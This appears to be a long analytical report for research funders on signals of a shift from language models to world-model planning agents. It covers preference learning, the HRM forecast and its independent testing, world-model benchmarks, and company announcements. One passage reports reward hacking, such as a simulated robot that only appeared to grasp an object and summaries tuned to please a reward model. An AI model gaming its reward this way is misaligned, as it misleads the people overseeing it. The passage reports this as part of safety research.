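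A correct signal can still be hard to interpret at the time. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recounts that the reasoning model o1 and its successor o3 convinced many people in early 2025 that transformative AI was close. In the second half of the year, those people moved their forecasts back, to later dates than they had given before reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models had become standard by then, so the early enthusiasts were right about what developers would use, even if they were wrong about the consequences.

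### What became of learning from human preferences

The history of preference learning is evidence that earlier safety work can keep some of its value when methods change. This gives funders less reason to wait until they know which method will win.

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, published a way to train an agent on a goal that nobody had written down. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. The answers trained a network called a reward model to score behavior. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores it gives to the two clips, the method assumes that the person prefers the first with probability

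$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

When the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the person's choices, while reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which the person made in less than an hour.

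In 2019 an OpenAI team applied the method to GPT-2, an earlier language model, with pieces of text in place of clips. The formula for the person's choice stayed the same, but the team added a penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the model's reward became

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The designer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI researchers used the method to train models to write summaries in 2020. In early 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same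 approach, and other developers soon adopted it.

Researchers' knowledge of how the method fails carried over too. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. The 2020 team found that training too hard against the reward model produced summaries that scored well but that people liked less. In both cases the system exploited errors in the reward model, and a planner that used a reward model as its cost function would do the same.

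Safety work can therefore remain useful after the dominant method changes, but preference learning may be an unusually favorable case. It needs only examples of behavior that a person can compare, so it does not depend on how the system chooses its actions. Some researchers worked on both the agents and the language models. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt preference learning, because it made their products more useful. Other researchers tested methods for penalizing side effects on simple simulated agents in the same years, but those methods have been used far less in language models.

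The transfer also took time. More than two years passed before the first test on a language model, and more than five before ChatGPT. The case suggests that work on planning agents could keep some value even if no shift comes, so a funder needs less evidence of a shift before moving.

### The alarm of July 2025

The false alarm began on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, testingthewaters argued that the field had concentrated too heavily on language models. Developers train these models on shuffled samples of text and usually freeze them before release, whereas people keep learning from one experience after another. The post grouped several projects that seemed closer to human learning, including test-time training, in which part of a network keeps learning as it reads, and the Hierarchical Reasoning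 Model (HRM), which the author considered the most promising.

The author gave about a 75 percent chance that, before 1 February 2026, this line of research would produce a new model at least as good with language as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The new model would have at most a tenth of GPT-4's parameters, and its developers would not have adapted or distilled it from a larger pretrained model. In the post, the author asked safety researchers to move some resources away from language models, study how to align a system that never stops learning, and ask the developers about their safety plans.

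Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, developed HRM, a model with 27 million parameters and two linked networks. The fast network updates its internal state at every step, and the slow one updates once every few steps. Each slow update uses the fast network's latest state and then gives that network a new starting point. After several of these cycles, the model produces an answer. It can feed its state back in and improve the answer over further rounds, and it learns to predict when to stop.

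*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that its model, HRM, scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2 percent. HRM was trained on about 1,000 examples and no general text. The paper also reported near-perfect results on hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the shortest path through large mazes, where the language models scored zero. It is unclear how much data the Sudoku result required, because the paper credits it to 1,000 examples but also attaches it to a version of the dataset with 3.8 million.

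The forecaster reasoned that HRM used thousands of times fewer parameters than o3-mini-high, so it would be a new paradigm even if much of that advantage disappeared at larger sizes. The forecaster also took the human brain as proof that efficient continuous learning was possible. Several commenters were doubtful. One pointed out that AlphaZero had probably needed only about 23 million parameters to master Go, so a small network that does one task well is not unusual. Another doubted that HRM's 27 million parameters could store much knowledge of the world. A third suspected that the developers would have built a GPT-4-level language model before publishing if they had seen an easy route to one.

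### What the prediction markets measured

A reader opened a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its price implied a 12 percent chance soon after it opened and 9 percent later. An October copy of Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025) also shows 9 percent. The market was closer to the truth than the forecast, but it counted only models based mainly on HRM, with fewer than 100 billion parameters, that beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks they shared. The forecast also counted models based on the other projects, so its probability should have been somewhat higher.

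Low prices on a play-money market are also imprecise, because a trader who thinks the true chance is 3 percent has to tie up a lot of play money to earn a little by betting against a 9 percent price. Prices are even less precise when a market has few traders. A related question, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, stood at 46 percent in August 2025, when it had three traders. By May 2026 it had 22 traders, and the price was 28 percent.

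The forecast also had a definition problem. A commenter noted that GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with 180 billion would meet the size condition, and that ordinary open models of about 70 billion already seemed roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The hard condition to meet was therefore that the new model be "inspired by" this research, which people could interpret in many ways. A funder who used such wording in a trigger might spend months arguing over whether its conditions had been met.

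### An outside test after two weeks

On 15 August 2025, about two weeks after the forecast, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published an independent test of HRM, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 41 percent on the public ones, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The hidden ARC-AGI-1 run took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize called 32 percent impressive for such a small model and found no sign that the developers had trained on the test answers.

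It then replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of its remaining lead. Most of the benefit came from the repeated rounds of improvement. A second round added 13 points, and eight rounds scored twice as high as one. The HRM paper had reported that its model more than doubled a transformer's score, but that comparison changed both the two-speed design and the learned stopping, so it could not show which mattered.

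ARC Prize also found that the system had learned particular puzzles more than a general skill. It still scored 31 percent when the researchers trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles used in the test, without the 560 others. The system received a code number for each puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose number it had not seen in training. Such a system has no obvious way to answer a new question in English.

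Later work supports the finding about repeated improvement. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that transformers that reuse the same layers also corrected their answers step by step over 16 rounds, while a plain transformer made no progress. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters and reported 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The research was making progress on puzzles, but the brain-inspired division into fast and slow networks was not the main cause.

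In the comments, the forecaster wrote that the ARC Prize result and the strong performance of GPT-5, OpenAI's new language model, had made a very rapid rise of a new method seem less likely. The forecaster was now less confident in the specific predictions but still thought the wider line of research could produce surprising results.

### The deadline and what came after

*2025 in AI predictions*, a roundup from early January 2026, graded the forecast false. The author pointed out that the forecast had nearly a month left and listed new papers that continued the trend. But no known model had met the conditions by the end of 1 February.

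Three months later Sapient did produce a language model based on HRM. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that took 46 hours and about $1,500 to train. The paper reports that it was competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had used roughly 100 to 400 times as much computing power. It compares less favorably with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 scores come from *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and, for the two mathematics tests, from *ChatGLM* (2024), so the testing conditions were not identical.

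| Benchmark | What it tests | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 56.2 | 52.9 |

HRM-Text was ahead on two of the six and far behind on general knowledge. It would have failed the forecast's standard even with three more months. It also lacked the unlimited memory that the author had expected from continuous learning. It could take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, and its developers trained it in the usual way, before use.

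They also trained it to predict the next token of an answer, given the question. With computing power held constant, two changes to the training method raised the MMLU score of an ordinary transformer of the same size from 40.6 to 53.2. Switching to the HRM design then raised it to 60.7. The training changes contributed more than the design, and both went into building a better language model. Other groups have since taken the same approach. *Mimir* (2026), for example, is another small language model built on the HRM design.

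### What a funder could learn from the false alarm

HRM was not a full planning agent. It turned a puzzle into an answer and improved that answer internally, but it did not predict how its actions would change an environment or compare the results with a stated objective. If the forecast had come true, that would have been strong evidence that a rival to the standard transformer could match GPT-4, but much weaker evidence that the most capable systems would plan with world models. A trigger for moving safety research toward planning agents should test for planning, because otherwise any promising new design will set it off.

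The case also supports checking before moving. The 2012 ImageNet network won by almost 11 points on images whose labels the organizers had kept hidden, and other teams soon built their own versions. HRM scored lower on hidden puzzles, and a standard design nearly matched it. Waiting for this kind of test would have delayed a funder by two weeks, which is negligible in a response that takes years. The delay would be harder to accept if Byrnes is right that a new method might go from impressive to superintelligent almost at once.

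Some of the work the author asked for did not need to wait. A few researchers could have contacted Sapient about its safety plans or begun work on systems that keep learning after release, without taking much away from language-model research. A standing program could take on such tasks whenever a new design attracts attention, while funders delay larger transfers of money and staff until outsiders have tested the design.

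## Benchmark results for world models and planners

Developers report progress in world models when a model generates realistic video, predicts physical events correctly, or helps a planner complete tasks. Only the last is direct evidence about planning agents, because a planner can fail with a model that generates convincing video and succeed with one that generates no images. Planners have completed short tasks with real robot arms and in simulation, but these experiments did not compare them with the best language-model agents on equal terms.

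### Realistic video

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, it generates interactive scenes that users can change by typing, for example to alter the weather or add a character. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. DeepMind says it simulates collisions and aerodynamics accurately, but acknowledges that objects can shift or drift, especially in longer sessions. In one experiment, the company's Gemini 4 Argon model broke robot tasks into steps, which Genie 4 then simulated. The newspaper reported no success rate for this experiment and no test of a planner that chose actions by comparing Genie 4's predictions.

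Even the two-minute figure is hard to interpret. The Indian Express describes it as double the limit of the previous version, Genie 3, which implies that Genie 3's limit was one minute. But *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that Genie 3's worlds stayed coherent for a few minutes. The two Genie 3 figures may measure different things.

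A research institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2 on 11 November 2026. PAN 2 takes an opening scene and a written description of an action, and produces a video of what might happen next. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported "advanced results" on six measures, including physical consistency and object persistence, but gave no figures. The six measures concern the quality of the model's predictions, and WAM mentioned no test in which an agent used those predictions to plan. The institute published the model's weights and code, so outside researchers can run such a test.

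### Predicting physical events

Zhang and colleagues note that early video benchmarks such as VBench measure visual quality and smoothness but do not check whether a scene obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks do check this. MVP, for example, asks the same question about two nearly identical videos that need opposite answers, and a system gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 25 percent, while people score about 93 percent. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reported 44.5 percent for a system built on Meta's world model, then the best result for its size. Later systems may have done better, though Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that leading models still failed to maintain basic physical consistency.

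Meta's researchers got the 44.5 percent score by connecting V-JEPA 2's video encoder to a language model, which produced the answers. The score does not measure the separate network that predicts the results of a robot's actions.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions more directly, with a method from developmental psychology. It treated a large difference between what the model predicted and what happened next as surprise. Surprise rose sharply in all three simulated environments when objects moved abruptly to random positions, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed color.

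A person can also test a world model by playing inside it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) chose 16 tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat. A human player completed 14 of them inside their model, Dreamer 4, and five inside the best competing model, Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. This test is closer to what a planner needs because it checks whether the model correctly predicts the effects of actions.

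### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, is a version of the design he advocates. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the encoder, together with a second network, to predict the representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter world model on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of the arm's movements. Given the recent frames, the arm's position and a possible action, this model predicts the representation of the next frame.

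As in the DINO-WM experiments, the planner tries to match a goal image. Using the cross-entropy method, it samples 800 possible actions, samples again near the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot plans again after every action.

The team tested the system in two laboratories that had not contributed to the robot data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements and does not plan.

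| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner's lead with cups is too large to be luck, but the individual success rates are imprecise. Sixteen successes in 20 attempts, or 80 percent, are consistent with a true success rate of about 56 to 94 percent. The planner also did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. The two tasks used different goal images, so success may depend heavily on details of the setup.

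Octo and V-JEPA 2 were trained on different data. Octo learned from more than 1 million robot recordings, and the team then trained it further on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2's robot video came. V-JEPA 2 learned from about 23,000 robot recordings but far more ordinary video. Neither of the systems the team compared it with used V-JEPA 2's encoder without a planner, so we can't tell from the results how much of the advantage came from planning.

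The researchers also did most of the long-range planning themselves. For picking up and placing an object, they supplied three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system moved from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimeters. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

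A further experiment shows that a model's ability to generate good video is a poor guide to how useful it is for planning. The team used the same kind of planner with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which had learned from 20 million hours of video, after training Cosmos further on the robot data. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, the planner using V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 50 percent. With Cosmos, it failed every attempt with both objects.

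Speed was part of the reason for the gap between Cosmos and V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. At 18 actions per task, that is about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 with Cosmos. More computing power might therefore narrow the gap. The V-JEPA 2 team also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

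### LeWorldModel in simulation

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. Its developers, who again included LeCun, wanted to solve a problem called collapse. If researchers train an encoder and a predictor together only to predict the next representation, the networks can succeed by giving every image the same representation. The predictions are then always right and useless for planning. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term in the quantity that training minimizes:

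$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted representation of the next image, *z*ₜ₊₁ is the actual one, and *Z* is a batch of representations. SIGReg grows as the batch departs from a bell-shaped distribution, so it penalizes identical representations. The designer chooses its weight, λ, which is usually 0.1.

The model's planner compares 300 sequences of actions in each round of its search. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: going through a door to a target (Two-Room), moving a two-jointed arm to a set position (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) later modified the model and compared success rates for planners using five world models.

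| World model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |
| Fast LeWorldModel with consistency penalty | 98% | 90% | 98% | 82% | 92.0% |

The original model predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up. Gao and Xu's version predicts the state after any number of planned actions directly from the current image, which also halved planning time. Their model predicts the final state in two ways, and the planner penalizes any plan for which the two predictions disagree. This consistency penalty works much like the uncertainty penalty on plan C in the earlier example. The average gain was small, at 1.5 points.

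These experiments also show that better predictions do not guarantee better plans. In Two-Room, Maes and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate the agent's position from each model's representation. The correlation between estimated and true position was 0.996 for LeWorldModel and PLDM but only 0.824 for DINO-WM. Yet DINO-WM's planner reached the target in every attempt, while LeWorldModel's did so in 87 percent. In Cube, DINO-WM's prediction error did not rise significantly when an object jumped to a new position, but its planner's success rate was still 12 percentage points higher than LeWorldModel's.

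The search method can matter more than the world model. With the same world model, LeWorldModel, the planner solved Push-T in 96 percent of attempts using the cross-entropy method, 84 percent using Adam (a common optimization method), and 26 percent using plain gradient descent. A comparison that changes both the world model and the search method cannot show which change helped.

Predictor size and image reconstruction also had large effects. Maes and colleagues tried three sizes of predictor, and the largest scored 87 percent on Push-T, compared with 96 percent for the medium one. They also tested whether learning to reconstruct images improves a world model, a question that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* left to experiments. Adding reconstruction lowered the Push-T score from 96 to 86 percent. This result covers only one simple task, and Dreamer 4, which learns to reconstruct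 images, works well in a more complicated world.

Published scores for the same model can differ by as much as the scores of rival models. Maes and colleagues report that DINO-WM scored 92 percent on Push-T in one comparison, while Gao and Xu report 74 percent. The difference may come from whether DINO-WM received measurements of the agent's position as well as images, since Maes and colleagues tried both versions. A funder who tracked this benchmark could mistake a change in the model's inputs for progress.

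LeWorldModel's four tasks are also short, with goals within 25 steps of the start, and Maes and colleagues name short planning horizons as a limitation. They trained a separate model for each task on at least 10,000 recorded episodes. They also tested three methods that act without planning, one based on imitation and two on reinforcement learning. But these methods used a different image encoder, so the results don't isolate the effect of planning either.

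### Dreamer 4 learns from imagined experience

Dreamer 4 had a much longer task, finding diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that found diamonds after learning without human examples, by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction because a half-trained robot cannot safely practice in the real world.

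Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, first learned a world model that predicts video from players' actions. It then learned a policy by imitating the players, and improved that policy with reinforcement learning on experience that the world model generated. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, in 29 percent of games and found diamonds in 0.7 percent, or seven games.

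One rival agent used Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images. The team trained it to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Gemma 3's original training used far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4's, but the Gemma agent only imitated players, while Dreamer 4 also practiced in its world model. Neither resembled a current language-model agent that reasons at length before acting.

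Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 without the imagined practice. Imitation learning worked better when built on the world model's representations than on Gemma 3's. Practice in the world model then raised success rates further and made the agent faster, with the largest benefit for the hardest items. This is good evidence that the world model contributed to the result. However, the researchers helped with the overall plan by giving the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to diamonds.

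The world model stayed consistent over only 9.6 seconds of play, much less than the two minutes DeepMind reports for Genie 4. It could still be used to train an agent for hour-long games, partly because the agent learned to estimate the reward that would come after each imagined sequence ended. How long a generated world stays consistent is therefore a weak indicator of its value for training an agent.

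Dreamer 4 acts on its trained policy without searching when it plays, so it is not a planning agent. A guardrail that rejects plans before the agent acts would have nothing to check. If this approach overtook language models, safety researchers would need to study how errors in imagined experience affect a policy, as well as how planners behave with a faulty model.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the problem of attribution

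ARC Prize, the organization that tested HRM, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score at release was 0.50 percent, as ARC Prize later recalculated it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the environments.

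Success on such tasks requires something like planning, since a system has to work out what its actions do and combine them to reach a goal. But the score does not show that Astra contains a separate world model and a search over actions, because a language model could make the same moves by writing out and revising its predictions, or by drawing on reinforcement learning in similar games.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with another ARC Prize harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier events given to the model. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

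Funders could attribute the score to a planner only if OpenAI disclosed that Astra has one and someone showed that the score falls without it. Until then, they should treat the result as very weak evidence of a shift to planning agents. If Astra turns out to be a language model that plans in text, its score would be evidence against a shift, because one might have expected a separate planner to win on unfamiliar interactive tasks.

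### What a better test would require

Zhang and colleagues found that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. They say high scores can hide weak physical reasoning or poor performance when conditions change. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, was also running a company that builds world models. Some newer benchmarks do test how useful a model is for action. WorldArena, for example, rates world models partly on how well they help train, test and plan robot behavior.

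A funder needs to know only whether planning is starting to outperform other methods, which takes less evidence than a safety regulator needs to judge whether a particular system will be safe in a particular place. A matched comparison could provide that evidence if it met the following conditions, which are illustrative and not a published standard.

| Condition | What the test requires | Error it guards against |
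|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent | The planner beats the best available language-model agent with similar data, computing power and human help | Mistaking extra resources or a weak rival for an advantage of planning |
| Unrelated tasks | It wins in two families of tasks, such as handling objects and using unfamiliar software | Mistaking a specialist for a general method |
| Ablation | The lead disappears when testers remove the search or replace the world model with a worse one | Crediting the planner with something another component did |
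| Independent replication | A group with no stake in the result repeats the win | Relying on luck, favorable tuning or a flawed setup |

The strong opponent is essential because MuZero would have passed a test that required only success in two kinds of game. It did very well at both board games and Atari video games.

Matching the two sides exactly may be impossible, because a language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens. A practical rule would let each side start from any existing model, then give both the same task-specific data, human help and computing budget for each attempt. The testers would report earlier training separately. A win by the planner would be stronger evidence if it had less earlier training than the language model.

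The tests must also take place in the real world or in a simulator that the competing developers did not train. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive in a world model that underestimates skidding in rain. The car learns to drive too fast, but still scores well if it is tested in the same model.

They also warn that thresholds tied to a category of world model are easy to game and soon become outdated, because developers increasingly combine the categories in one system. The ablation avoids some of this difficulty because it tests whether a system does worse without its search, whatever the developer calls the system. It can therefore also be applied to a language model with a planner inside it.

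The number of attempts also limits which differences a test can detect. If two systems' true success rates are 70 and 50 percent, testers need about 93 attempts with each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates are 60 and 50 percent, they need about 390 each. Meta's robot tests had 20 attempts per task, enough to detect the largest differences but not moderate ones.

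### How current results compare

None of the main experiments meets all four conditions, though a full search of the literature might find one that comes closer.

| Result | Strong opponent | Unrelated tasks | Ablation | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | No, an imitation policy | No, one robot arm | Partial: a different world model, but also fewer candidates | No, the developers' own tests in two laboratories |
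| LeWorldModel | No, other small systems | No, four simple motion tasks | Partial: different search methods | Partial: Gao and Xu built on it |
| Dreamer 4 | Partial: Gemma 3, trained only to imitate | No, Minecraft | Partial: no imagined practice, but the agent never searches | No, the developers' own tests |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Not a test of a known planner | No, one benchmark | No | ARC Prize ran the test |

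Gao and Xu's work is limited as a replication of LeWorldModel. They timed the model on their own hardware, but they list the same 96 percent Push-T score that Maes and colleagues reported, so they may have copied it instead of training the model again.

Requiring independent wins in two families of tasks would make the signal more reliable but easier to miss. With the invented figures used earlier for a single matched comparison, false alarms would fall from 20 to 4 percent and the likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to 9, but the chance of seeing the signal when a shift was coming would fall from 60 to 36 percent. Replication would also take time, and funders might have little left to respond if they waited until a planner had won everywhere. A win in one family, with a convincing ablation, would therefore be worth treating as an early warning.

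Funders do not have to wait for developers to run the comparison, because the code for V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel is public, as are PAN 2's weights. An independent group could test planners that use these models against current language-model agents. The language models would probably do better on most tasks at first, but the results would give later tests a baseline for measuring whether the gap was closing.

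## What developers announce and what experts forecast

A company knows its own plans long before outsiders can test the results, so its announcements could give funders an earlier warning than any benchmark. But announcements are easier to slant, because most people who talk about world models are raising money, selling something or recruiting staff. Survey respondents and forecasters usually have less at stake, but few surveys or forecasting questions cover which design the most capable systems will use.

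### What a statement costs the speaker

A statement is evidence of a shift only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if no shift had occurred. LeCun set out his case for world models in a 2022 paper and has repeated it since. In April he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In July he told the RAISE conference that language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

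LeCun may well be right, but he would make such a remark whether or not a shift is coming. Suppose the chance of hearing one from him in a given quarter is 95 percent if a shift is coming and 90 percent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which would raise a funder's estimate of the probability of a shift from 10 to 10.5 percent.

Now suppose the head of a company that makes its money from language models announced that a planning agent would replace them. This person has good reason to keep quiet, because customers and investors would immediately ask what the current product was worth. If the chance of hearing the announcement is 10 percent with a shift and 1 percent without, the likelihood ratio is 10, and hearing it raises the estimated chance of a shift from 10 to 53 percent. These figures are invented, but the two speakers' announcements do differ in how much they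 should change the estimate.

What developers do is usually better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he abandoned his doctorate to found Overworld, a company that builds interactive game worlds. He clearly meant what he said about language-model research running out of fundamental questions, but founding a game-world company doesn't show that he expects progress in planning agents.

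### AMI Labs

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025. *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) attributes his departure to a difference of vision, since Meta was putting billions of dollars into language models. His company, AMI Labs, launched in Paris in January 2026, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alex LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta, as chief executive. Its stated goal is to build a planning agent in the full sense.

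The newsletter writer siliconsandstudio reports in *TECH-EXTRA* that AMI raised $1.03 billion in the largest first funding round in European history, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors in that round therefore own about 23 percent of a company valued at $4.53 billion.

Investors could have made this investment without thinking AMI will probably succeed. If the company would be worth $100 billion after a success and nothing after a failure, they would break even at a 4.5 percent chance of success, ignoring the years they must wait for a return. AMI could also make them rich by selling software to factories and hospitals, even if language models remained the most capable systems. Fortune (2026) noted that venture capitalists are backing world models even though the near-term uses are less obvious than those of AI coding tools.

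AMI has not announced a product. In February, Becher quoted LeBrun as saying the first usable technology would take "about one year", with healthcare, robotics, wearables and industrial automation as the first targets. In September, co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference panel that the company was still doing research, and later wrote that it had no plans to announce products or timelines, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. This is compatible with LeBrun's estimate, which runs until early 2027.

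In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field, 蒋 (2026) considers V-JEPA 2 the fullest public demonstration of LeCun's approach to date. Meta released the model in June 2025, before AMI existed.

LeCun also predicted at an MIT symposium that world models would be the dominant AI architecture "within three to five years" (Tech Brew, 2025), or between about late 2028 and late 2030. At Brown he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. Both predictions could come true, since an architecture can dominate the market long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

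Nothing so far counts against the first prediction, because its window has not opened. But LeCun did not say how to measure dominance. The July 2025 forecast about brain-inspired models was easier to check because it had a deadline and a list of conditions, and outsiders could see that it had failed.

### World Labs and its sale to AMD

Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024 to work on what she calls spatial intelligence. The company raised $1 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to siliconsandstudio. Its first commercial product, Marble, creates 3D worlds that users can download. In September the company introduced Atlas, a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data.

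World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) mentions helping robots plan actions as one purpose of world models, but the tasks listed for Atlas (generating, reconstructing and simulating scenes) don't involve choosing an action. The company calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", meaning it generates new views from the views it already has. In that respect it is closer to a language model than to LeCun's design.

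On 28 September AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports that the companies expect to complete the sale by the end of 2026 and that Fei-Fei Li will then become AMD's chief scientist. AMD expects World Labs' research to show what future AI systems will need from its chips. Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play".

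World Labs cost AMD less than 1 percent of its own market value, based on roughly 1.6 billion AMD shares that closed at about $608 that day. AMD also sells chips to developers of language models, so its business does not depend on world models succeeding. Its rival Nvidia took a similar position by investing in World Labs while developing its own Cosmos models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. The sale is reasonable evidence that chipmakers expect demand from systems that generate video and 3D scenes, but it provides very little evidence about planning agents.

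### Google DeepMind's hybrid

Google DeepMind has linked world models to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several announcements. In the August 2025 announcement of Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". When the company announced Genie 4 in October 2026, it described simulating the world as "a crucial aspect of building AGI". The second statement adds little to the first, and neither required Google to give anything up.

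The way DeepMind built Genie 4 is more informative. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, advertise "steering powered by Gemini models", which are Google's language models. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a goal into steps, checks the generated frames to see whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan if a person intervenes. In the robotics experiment mentioned earlier, Gemini 4 Argon passed its steps to Genie 4 as text captions, and together they simulated a humanoid robot playing checkers.

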